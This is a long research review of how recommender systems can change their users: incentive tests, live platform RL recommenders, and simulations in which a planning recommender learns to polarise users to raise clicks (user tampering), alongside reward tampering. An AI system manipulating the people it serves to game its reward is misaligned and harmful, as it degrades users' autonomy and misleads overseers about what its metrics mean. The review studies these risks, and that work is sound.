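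Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, which a longer time-scale can't explain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's present and past actions, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time and so collects the higher reward. In their example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, because its own previous move was to cooperate, but the original defector earns −0.5. One step later both earn −0.5, and the outer loop begins to replace them with cooperators. Because an agent gains from defecting only once, defection doesn't take over.

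The same correlation can distort the estimates of an algorithm that has no outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 keeps an average of each action's rewards and usually takes the action with the higher average. If the previous move were equally often cooperation and defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move mostly records −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so cooperating has the higher average.

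In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in the main paper, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Across all 30 runs, 10 agents failed the test. These failures needed a special starting point, with an artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and a first state in which the agent had already cooperated. Without it, the agents always learned to defect. The test shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but the failure depends on that starting point and on the agent not observing its previous move. A recommender with good information about each user's state could compare actions within the same state, where the myopic choice always gives the higher immediate reward.

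### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses which article to put at the top. The user then clicks an article at random, with a higher chance for topics that interest them more. The network learns to predict the click.

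After each visit, the loyalty of that user type rises or falls by 0.03 times its interest in the top article, which produces covariate shift. Its interest in the top article's topic always rises by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales all its interests to a fixed total length, which weakens the others. These changes in interest produce concept shift. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

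The recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner, changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests faster and by more. In most runs, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that level, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused less drift than the ordinary ones. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

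Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, so these results are no evidence that real readers respond this way. Ordinary recommenders also changed their users, which is the by-product that reallyeli described. The experiment isolates the additional drift caused by selecting recommenders for accuracy, which Russell's explanation depends on. The size of this additional drift depends on the settings, and the pattern held only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

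### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It trains N learners on N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step, so that at step t learner i works in copy (i + t) mod N. A learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma test loses 0.5 in reward, and the learner that takes its place receives the extra 1. Since population-based training ranks learners against one another, cooperating helps a competitor. If there are more learners than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own cooperation.

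In both unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in a population of ten with an interval of one step. It also made every Q-learning run pass.

The method had no noticeable effect on the speed or extent of the drift on the news site when combined with population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly slowed learning. It assumes that the copies stay alike, but the simulated audiences started out the same and then diverged, so the right recommendation in one copy could be wrong in another. Krueger and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't suit this environment and that recommenders need some other remedy.

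### Long-horizon training at real platforms

Several platforms have used long-horizon training in live products. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in production at YouTube that selects candidates from millions of videos. It again uses REINFORCE, but here the reward for a recommendation includes the user's later responses, such as clicks and watch time, with more distant responses counting less.

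The system learns from logs of what earlier recommenders showed, because it can't try out a video without showing it to a real person. To correct for the earlier recommenders' choices, training multiplies the weight of each logged choice by π/β, the probability that the new model would make that choice divided by the probability that the old ones did. A full correction would also account for the new model bringing users into different states, but Chen and colleagues leave that out because it makes the estimates too noisy. Training can therefore attribute to a video the extra watching that followed it in the logs, including any that came from a change in the user. It can't directly estimate where a long series of the new model's own choices would lead, and gets data on this only as each version adds to the logs.

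The New Statesman, citing the New York Times, reported that Minmin Chen, one of the developers, told a conference that the system could "lead the users towards a different state". In reinforcement learning, "state" means the system's summary of the user's history, so the remark need not refer to a change in what people want. It does show that the developers expected to move users on from familiar content. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the learned policy ran only part of YouTube's recommender and that the company judged it by watch time. It also reports that each version that won a live test became the control for the next.

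In 2019, YouTube's ranker, which orders the candidate videos, still estimated only immediate engagement. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live experiment with a version that kept the same network and input features but estimated cumulative engagement over a limited number of days. For three weeks, a small fraction of users received recommendations from this version, and their sessions had consistently more engagement time than those of users with the existing ranker. Because the two models differed mainly in what they learned to predict, the comparison is good evidence that a longer horizon increases engagement. It does not establish why, since a system can raise later engagement by changing users or by finding videos that lead naturally to others.

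Facebook went further with notifications, the case Flodorner had raised in the 2021 thread. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti et al., 2018) explains that Facebook used to choose notifications by a weighted score of predicted responses, much as X ranks posts. For certain types of notification, it replaced this score with Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of sending and of not sending, and sends the notification if the difference is large enough. The model was rewarded for users' activity on Facebook and penalized slightly for each notification. It was retrained every day on data from people whose notifications it controlled. In a live test, it performed as well as the old system at first and then better.

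Gauci and colleagues at Facebook also built a tool that checks whether a problem needs reinforcement learning. It looks for a feature of the user's state that the system's actions influence and that also predicts reward. If there is none, they advise treating the problem as a bandit. This is close to a test for whether the system has an incentive to change its users, although the feature may be harmless, such as the number of notifications already sent.

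Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, trains a recommender directly on how soon people come back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) measures the gap between the last request in one session and the first request in the next, and minimises the discounted sum of these gaps. At each request, the system chooses eight weights for the models that predict responses such as watch time, likes and follows, and a ranking formula uses those weights to choose six videos. The discount factor is 0.95 per session, so the gap after the fifteenth session counts about half as much as the gap after the first. For someone who opens the app several times a day, the objective mostly covers the next few days, and a change in the user that took months to shorten the gaps would hardly count.

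Kuaishou compared this system with a widely used automatic search for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, people in the test group opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher, and Kuaishou then launched the system fully. Cai and colleagues also tested the effect of the horizon in a simulator based on public data. A basic version with a discount factor of 0 brought users back after an average of 2.001 days, and one with a discount factor of 0.9 after 1.961 days.

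Later work at Kuaishou optimizes for the long-term relationship between a viewer and a particular creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports gains of 0.131% in watch time and 0.021% in weekly retention, in tests on 20% of users of the company's short-video feed in late 2024. *AURO* (2023) also uses reinforcement learning to improve retention on a short-video platform, and includes live tests. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) takes a simpler approach. It estimates how one recommendation affects a listener's expected lifetime reward if the existing recommender makes all later choices, then updates the policy once.

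The trend is not uniform. YouTube's newer language-model generator and LinkedIn's ranker both learn by supervised prediction. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) optimises the discounted return within a single session, which leaves out anything that happens after the user closes the app. Its evidence comes from offline evaluation.

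These systems meet the technical condition that Russell's argument requires, because their training can favour a choice for its later effect on the user. But they are rewarded for watch time, activity and return visits, not for the user's predictability itself.

### Myopic algorithms with long-term rewards

A myopic algorithm can still act on long-term effects if its designers put them into the reward. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that if the immediate reward includes a bonus equal to the best achievable future value of the user's next state, even a bandit will choose the best long-term policy. In the example of items A and B with γ = 0.9, suppose the designers estimate future clicks under a recommender that always shows A. They add 4.5 to A's immediate 0.5 and 6.3 to B's immediate 0.3. The bandit then compares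 5 with 6.6 and chooses B, the item that changes the user, although it optimises only one step. Whether a system is myopic therefore depends on what its reward measures as well as on its discount factor.

A long-horizon system can also fail to learn to change its users. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that immediate rewards may dominate the training if each recommendation changes a user only slightly and the data are noisy, though it also points to methods that amplify small changes so that the algorithm can learn from them. A system can therefore have an incentive to change its users without acting on it, which supports zdgroff's doubts about the systems of 2021.

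### Whether live tests act as an outer loop

Platforms also select their models by live A/B tests. Gauci and colleagues write that without a reliable way to evaluate models offline, companies would have to run many such tests to find the best model and settings. YouTube makes each winner the control for the next test. This process has the same structure as population-based training, which scores several versions, keeps the best and starts again from it. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, so it is an inference that these tests can reveal an incentive as population-based training does.

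The design of the tests supports the inference. Cai and colleagues split users at random into two groups and kept each group on its own recommender for more than 100 days, so each score includes any lasting change in the group. Context swapping is meant to break up this arrangement. A platform could do something similar by reassigning users among versions every day, but it could then no longer measure retention, because no version would keep its users long enough.

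Tests on large platforms can detect small effects. Cai and colleagues treat a 0.01% gain in retention as statistically significant at Kuaishou's scale, so a lasting change too small to guide training might still determine which version the platform keeps. But a short test can miss a slow change, as in the earlier example of gradual steering. *KuaiFormer* (2024), which describes another Kuaishou model, relies on a one-week test in which watch time rose by 0.126% to 0.411%.

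Live tests are weaker than the outer loop in the experiments in other ways. Systems failed the unit tests only when populations were large and intervals were short, but a company that compares a few versions for weeks at a time has a small population and long intervals. Scoring on retention instead of accuracy also removes the incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, because losing them lowers the score. Selecting for retention could still favour a version that changes the users who stay.

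The published results can't show whether this has happened. At Kuaishou the gain in app openings grew steadily for 80 days, then sharply until day 100, and Cai and colleagues attribute the growth to the system's continued training. The same curve would appear if the test group were slowly forming a habit. Cai and colleagues don't report switching that group back to the old recommender, which would separate the two explanations because only a habit would keep app openings higher for a while after the switch.

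## User tampering by recommenders that plan ahead

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023, first posted in 2021) asked whether a recommender trained on long-run engagement would learn to manipulate its users' opinions to increase that engagement. They credit the worry to Russell. They called this behaviour user tampering, defined it formally and looked for it in a small simulation.

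### Causal influence diagrams

The definitions use a method for working out what a system has reason to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a task as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect variables without forming a loop. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for the score. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the system can observe when it decides.

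In their example, a content recommender's choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision can change its score through that variable. Formally, let U be the score, X the variable, and X_d the value X would take if the system made decision d. U_{X_d} is the score the system would get if X took that value but the system's actual decision stayed the same. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U_{X_d} for some d differs from the expected value of U.

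In the earlier example with items A and B, a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 shows B, for an expected 6.6 discounted clicks. If it still showed B but the user's later tastes were those that A would have produced, the total would fall to 0.3 + 4.5 = 4.8. The difference of 1.8 comes entirely from the change in the user's tastes, so the planner has an instrumental control incentive on those tastes. At a discount factor of 0, later tastes don't affect the score, so the system shows A and has no such incentive.

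Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows for such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from a decision through X to the score. There can therefore be an incentive on the opinions a user holds after seeing the posts, but not on the user's original opinions, which affect clicks but which the system can't alter. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise its click rate with posts that induce strong emotions.

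A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one variable can depend on another, and the actual dependence may be zero. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) therefore warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal (something the system can bring about that would raise its reward) but can never prove that one exists.

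### The path through the user's opinions

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the method to a typical reinforcement learning recommender. Its state records how the user responded to recent recommendations, such as their clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. The reward depends on whether the user clicked, which can be determined by comparing successive states.

They use two imaginary students to show that this record leaves out things about a user that affect clicks. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable, θ, for what the record leaves out. θ corresponds to what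 this debate calls a preference.

Two kinds of path now lead from a recommendation to reward. On the first, the recommendation affects the next record of clicks, which determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this path safe, because the designers want the system to earn clicks by showing people things they like. The second path makes tampering possible, because the recommendation changes θ, which affects how the user responds to a later recommendation, and that response produces reward.

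### Learnable and exploited

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable for a recommender if, at some time, the system has an instrumental goal to affect θ, the user's hidden state, meaning that it can influence θ and would gain more reward by doing so. They say the recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its learned policy recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

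The definitions separate an opportunity for tampering from its use, much as Krueger and colleagues separate an incentive that is present from one that a learner pursues. The first definition is broad. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so θ covers information as well as taste. Introducing a viewer to a new YouTube channel to get more clicks later would count as tampering even if the viewer's tastes stayed the same.

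The second definition makes the dispute over Russell's claim testable by turning reallyeli's question, whether training would select as much extreme content if that content changed nobody, into a comparison of two policies. With items A and B, a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 shows B but would show A if B left the user unchanged, so it exploits tampering. A bandit shows A in both cases, so it does not. If we add an item C that gets a click 60% of the time and makes the user click 70% of the time afterwards, both systems choose C whether or not it changes the user. Neither exploits tampering, even though the user changes. This case fits the rival explanation, that immediate clicks are enough to account for the choice.

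An experimenter running this test would have to compare many training runs of each kind, because two runs can differ by chance and a difference in a single state satisfies the definition. A myopic ranker that retrains on users it has polarised also learns from different data than it would have if they had stayed the same, so its policy can differ between the two worlds without any planning. It is stronger evidence of planning if the system gives up immediate clicks in one world and not in the other. The clean comparison is possible only in simulation, because nobody can stop recommendations from affecting real people.

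### Why remedies for reward tampering fail here

Researchers had already studied a related problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. Everitt and colleagues (2019) describe a toy world where an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The optimal agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

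They mention Russell's social media example as a possible case of tampering with the reward process, if algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes when the intended task is to serve useful content. Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. A recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks or likes into numbers. Tampering with users doesn't change that rule, but it does change the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, because the user is now more likely to click. A recommender would be tampering with its reward function if it rewrote the platform's software to count every post as clicked.

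The distinction affects the choice of remedy. In the reward problem, the hidden parameters define the reward function. The agent's actions don't change their intended value, and the agent goes wrong by altering its own version of them. In the recommendation problem, the hidden parameter is the user's taste, which the recommendations change and most systems don't estimate explicitly.

Three of the remedies therefore don't carry over to recommender systems. The first is an agent that evaluates the future by its present reward function and accounts for how later changes to that function would alter its behaviour. The second learns the intended reward function directly from what users tell it. The third uses the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, harmless policy had been in control. All three assume that the hidden parameters carry no information about the next state. In recommendation,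 those parameters are the user's tastes, and the next state is a record of clicks, which depend on taste. If the designers removed the record of past successes, the system would lose the information it needs to learn which recommendations work.

A fourth remedy, which doesn't need that assumption, is for the agent to plan as if its present reward function would last. The equivalent for a recommender is to reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts, so that changing the user's opinions no longer raises its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this could work in theory, but it requires a detailed model of each user and a way to update it when tastes change for other reasons. Without those updates, someone who became interested in politics independently would keep seeing little of it. The two conclude that research on reward tampering offers no "quick fix"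 for user tampering.

### The simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a recommender on simulated users. In each episode, it makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last recommendation counts about 97% as much as a click on the first. The recommender trains on five users, whose initial chances of clicking are as follows.

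| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Recommendations change users only by showing them posts from the other side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the click probabilities at 0.75 because a user who clicked on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic.

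The recommender's only input is a record of how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked, which doesn't identify the user. There are about 1.9 million possible records, few enough for tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate of long-term value for each action in each state. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this over deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values, because the tabular method provably converges towards the best policy. A deep learner that didn't tamper might only have failed to find the better strategy.

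They evaluated the learned policy on 10,000 episodes for each user. With left-wing users, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. With right-wing users, it did the reverse.

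The policy kept close to the centrist's initial tastes, because it could not gain by polarising that user. The second definition requires a comparison with a recommender trained on users whom recommendations leave unchanged. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the policy with two other recommenders but do not report training one on such users, so the centrist is the closest the experiment comes to that comparison. Even so, it is hard to explain a long run of right-wing posts to a left-wing user except by the gain from polarising that user, since the policy has already identified the user and these posts get few clicks.

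They also tested the policy on four users not used in training: an extreme left-wing user, an extreme right-wing user, and a left-wing and a right-wing user who both disliked centrist posts. The same three phases appeared, so the policy had learned a strategy that worked across political leanings in this small simulation.

### How much tampering gains

One of the two recommenders used for comparison chose posts at random. The other, a crude baseline, chose at random for the first third of the episode and then always used the source with the best average result so far. This baseline earned about as much total reward as the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because the algorithm learned to tamper every time they retrained it, although a policy that didn't aim to polarise anyone would have done about as well. It could also reassure a platform, since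 forbidding tampering would reduce the reward only slightly.

Neither reading is secure, because the baseline also polarises users by accident. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the chance of a click by 1.1, an invented figure. A recommender that always shows the strong-left user left-wing posts averages 12 clicks. A planner that already knew the user could show seven right-wing posts, raise the chance of a click on left-wing posts to the cap of 0.75, and average about 18. If it first uses seven left-wing and centrist posts to profile the user, it averages about 14.5. The baseline's ten random posts include about three right-wing ones, which raise the chance of a click to about 0.55, and it averages about 13 if it then settles on the left-wing source. Most of the planner's apparent advantage disappears because it has to use some posts for profiling and the baseline benefits from the same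 effect.

The strength of the effect also matters. The first right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks, which the recommender recovers over 30 recommendations only if the post raises the user's later chance of clicking by at least 2.6%. Over 300 recommendations, a rise of about 0.25% would be enough. On a platform that people use every day, a recommender can therefore gain clicks from a very small influence, but only if the influence lasts, as it does in the simulation, and training can detect it.

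These gains are in clicks, so they fit Russell's account of engagement better than his account of predictability. But the strong-left user also becomes more predictable on left-wing posts, because as the chance of a click rises from 0.4 to 0.75, the noise p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 to about 0.19.

### Does opposing content polarise people?

The polarisation rule comes from research on backfire, in which people who meet an opposing view move further from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite a field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), who paid Twitter users to follow a bot that retweeted influential accounts from the other side. According to *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), Republicans became substantially more conservative after a month, while the shift among Democrats was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore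 clearly supports the rule only for Republicans.

Later results are mixed. In *Mitigating the Backfire Effect Using Pacing and Leading*, Yang, Qureshi and Zaman (2020) ran bots on Twitter among users who opposed immigration and measured how often these users posted extreme anti-immigration language. A bot that posted only pro-immigration content and also contacted the users produced backfire compared with a control group, though Yang and colleagues stress that their findings have many limitations. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no backfire in a series of survey experiments, according to *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021). The same paper describes a survey experiment in which opposing views from experts polarised people further on the issue, while those from celebrities had no effect.

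Levy (2021) offered Facebook users an incentive to like partisan news outlets and found that exposure to opposing news reduced affective polarisation (dislike of the other side). Bail measured positions on issues, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they show that the same exposure can move people in different ways on different measures. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* adds that large platform experiments on feed composition found little effect on attitudes.

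*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of experiments and models, concludes that a model built on backfire needs a clear explanation of why it happens, as well as evidence that it sometimes does. It also reports an experiment by Mäs and Flache in which people could become polarised by exchanging arguments, without anyone moving away from an opposing view. On this evidence, backfire occurs in some settings, and a simulation in which every opposing post polarises every partisan overstates it.

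### Planning without backfire

Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their model simplifies polarisation, but their argument needs only some causal effect for the algorithm to exploit, so it would hold with a different one. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that users move towards what they see. Each user's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, pulled partly towards the recommended position, partly towards other users' opinions and partly back to its starting value. Users engage more with content close to their own opinion. The platform shows everyone the same position, as a television channel does.

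Sprenger and colleagues compare a recommender that always shows the average of current opinions with an idealised planner that knows exactly how opinions will respond. In their numerical example, a network with one radical user, the planner gets more engagement and shifts opinions further.

A two-user case in their model, with invented numbers and no contact between the users, shows why. The first user starts with an opinion of 0.2 and is easy to persuade, with a weight of 0.8 on the recommendation and 0.2 on the starting opinion. The second starts at 1 and is stubborn, with the weights reversed. The averaging recommender settles on content at 0.84, which moves the first user's opinion to 0.71. The planner settles on content at about 0.95, which moves it to 0.80. By choosing content close to the stubborn user's opinion and shifting the persuadable user's opinion toward it, the planner lowers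 the total squared distance between opinions and content from 0.033 to 0.024.

This result depends on both users seeing the same thing. If the recommender could show each user their own starting opinion, the distance would be zero, no opinion would move, and the planner would gain nothing by changing opinions. In this model, personalisation, which critics often blame for polarisation, removes the incentive to change users' opinions.

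### Deep learning and more realistic users

The closest test that uses deep learning is the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. Its simulated users have a political belief between −1 and 1, and posts come in seven categories from far left to far right. Users move towards posts close to their belief and away from distant ones, so the algorithm can also shift their beliefs through this backfire effect. Users who see too many posts they don't like may leave.

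A deep Q-learning agent rewarded for any click reached a click rate of 0.60 over episodes of up to 500 recommendations, compared with 0.61 for a crude baseline. The agent shifted beliefs little on average, though users gathered around one point on the left and one on the right, with fewer at the extremes. An agent rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right posts pushed users to both ends of the scale, with a click rate of 0.59. It first showed mildly partisan posts, which built up engagement, and then extreme ones, and it sometimes showed far-left posts to users who leaned right.

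This doesn't refute Kasirzadeh and Evans. In the thesis, the chance of a click depends on the distance between post and user, so an extreme user who sees extreme posts clicks no more often than a moderate user who sees moderate ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarisation directly raises the click rate. Together, the results suggest that a planning recommender will polarise people when polarised people click more, and will mostly leave them alone when they don't. This depends on Russell's third premise, that some user states produce a better score than others, which neither simulation can test.

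How much this matters in practice depends on how many platforms use recommenders that plan. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that tampering is learnable in nearly all leading reinforcement learning designs, but those designs are still not the norm. *RecoMind* (2025) reports engagement gains from reinforcement learning in a live test on a video platform, but it describes switching an industrial system from supervised to reinforcement learning as costly and risky, and its objective covers only a single session.

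Kasirzadeh and Evans asked for replications with deep Q-learning, longer episodes, more varied sources and users who respond as real people do. A search for such work from 2024 to 2026 found none, but the tools have improved. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation policy against a learned simulator of users. When its developers altered a simulated user's history, the predicted interest in related items dropped sharply, so the simulated users respond to what they have already seen. The developers describe the simulator as a useful stand-in for real rewards, not a perfect predictor of human behaviour, and they did not look for tampering. Training the same policy twice, once against this simulator and once against a version whose users' tastes stay fixed, would apply the second definition to a much richer population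 than five users and three sources.

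## Does using a recommender make behaviour narrower and easier to predict?

In those simulations, a recommender that planned ahead polarised users because polarised users clicked more later. A recommender that doesn't plan ahead might also make its users' behaviour narrower and easier to predict, just by retraining on what they click. Testing this requires a measure of how predictable a person is.

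### Measuring predictability

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, define the predictability of a sequence as the highest accuracy any method could reach in guessing each item from the ones before it. The best method always guesses the most probable next item. If, given what a reader has read so far, there is a 60% chance that their next article is about politics, the best method guesses politics and is right 60% of the time. The reader's predictability is the average of this accuracy over their possible histories.

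Researchers can't observe these probabilities directly, so they usually start from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For choices with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A reader who sticks to one topic has an entropy of 0, and one who divides their reading equally among ten topics has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

This simple version ignores the order of the choices. A reader who alternates between politics and sport scores 1 bit, the same as one who tosses a coin each time, although the first reader's next choice is certain. A method from data compression takes order into account. For each position in the history, it finds the length of the shortest run of choices starting there that has not occurred earlier. In a repetitive history these runs are long, because most short ones have already occurred. The entropy estimate is ln t divided by the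 average length, where t is the number of choices, so repetition lowers it.

In 2010 Song and colleagues showed how to turn entropy into a limit on accuracy. For a person with entropy S who chooses among C options, the limit Π solves

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(C − 1).

The right-hand side is the entropy of someone who picks their favourite option with probability Π and spreads the remaining choices evenly over the others. No other pattern of choices with the same Π has higher entropy, so a person with entropy S can't be more predictable than Π. Applied to mobile phone records, this method gave a limit of about 93% for predicting people's next location.

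The limit calculated from entropy can be far higher than the accuracy any predictor could achieve. If a reader devotes 45% of their reading to each of two topics and spreads the other 10% evenly over eight more, in random order, the best possible guess is right 45% of the time. But the entropy is about 1.67 bits, which gives a limit of about 74%. The limit also depends on what counts as a choice. Xu and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues found it varies with how finely researchers divide space and time. Similarly, a reader may be easy to predict by topic and hard to predict by article.

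Recommenders raise a further difficulty because they show lists and succeed if the user picks anything on them. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation*, point out that the obvious adjustment, replacing C − 1 with C − N for a list of N items, hardly changes the limit. With 10,000 items, going from one guess to ten changes the last logarithm by about 0.001 bits. Their method instead uses data on the whole group to estimate how probable a user's second, third and later choices are relative to the first.

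The most direct measure of predictability is held-out prediction error. Researchers train a model on a person's earlier choices and test it on later ones. But the error depends on the model as well as the person, so it can fall because a platform has installed a better model, even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

*On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that people who mostly choose popular items tend to be more predictable by these measures than people who choose many rare ones. This fits the idea that a recommender could make its users more predictable by steering them all to the same popular items. But the paper compares different people, so it can't establish that a recommender made any of them more predictable.

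### A narrow feed and a changed person

Suppose someone would choose equally often among ten topics, but their feed offers only two. The entropy of their topic choices falls from 3.3 bits to 1, and the best guess of the next topic is right 50% of the time instead of 10%. If the feed goes back to offering all ten, both figures return to their old values, because the reader's tastes never changed.

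A second reader has the same feed for a year and loses interest in the other eight topics. When the full choice returns, this reader still reads about only two topics. The two readers' logs are identical while the narrow feed is running, and differ only when both choose from a menu that the recommender has not selected for them. A platform's own data record what people did with the items it showed them, so they can't distinguish narrow consumption from a lasting change in interests unless the platform varies what it shows.

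Behaviour can also narrow across a group. If the members all read widely but read the same articles, they are easy to predict because any member's history is a good guide to the others'. Researchers call this homogenisation, and it can increase while each person's reading stays as varied as before.

### Retraining on data the recommender shaped

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates how this can happen without any planning. Each simulated world has 100 users with fixed tastes. Every user gets some value, or utility, from each item, and knows on average 98% of it before choosing. In each round, ten new items appear and every user consumes one item they have not consumed before.

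Users weigh an item's position in the list as well as its value. They multiply the value they know about by n^−0.8, where n is the item's rank, and choose the item with the highest score. An item worth 0.5 in first place scores 0.5, while one worth 0.8 in second place scores about 0.46, so the user takes the first although they would enjoy the second more. The recommender then trains on that choice as if it showed what the user prefers, and its next ranking reflects the mistake.

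Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one given each item's true value to each user. The first of the four recommended the most popular items, the second items with attributes the user had liked, and the third items the user's contacts had chosen. The fourth used matrix factorisation, a statistical model of all users' past choices that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers. In one set of runs, the recommenders trained once after 50 rounds and then ran for 50 more. In the other, they started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90 on all the data so far.

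To measure homogenisation, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two users who have each read ten articles, five of them the same, score 5/15, or one third. People with similar tastes should consume some of the same items anyway, so the researchers subtracted the score the same pair would have had with the ideal recommender.

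When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the recommenders were retrained repeatedly, all except the random one made users more similar than ideal, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most under the popularity recommender and least under the one that matched attributes.

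Simulated users who got less utility from the system were generally more homogenised. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes, which a simple model of users represents poorly, may be harmed more. This is a correlation, and the same poor fit could cause both. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the training data to correct for the recommender's influence raised utility and reduced homogenisation.

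Tastes in the simulation can't change, so all of this narrowing is in behaviour. A company that looked only at its logs would see its users' behaviour converging and could wrongly conclude that their preferences had converged too. The same data would also distort its accuracy tests because, as Chaney and colleagues note, held-out data collected under one recommender favour similar recommenders.

### When tastes follow the recommendations

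A retraining loop can have stronger effects if people also come to like what they see. Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied such loops, which they called degenerate, in one of the earliest models of this kind. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), the interaction between recommender and user produces echo chambers and filter bubbles in that model. The writer Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in 2011 to describe how personalisation can cut people off from content that doesn't match their preferences.

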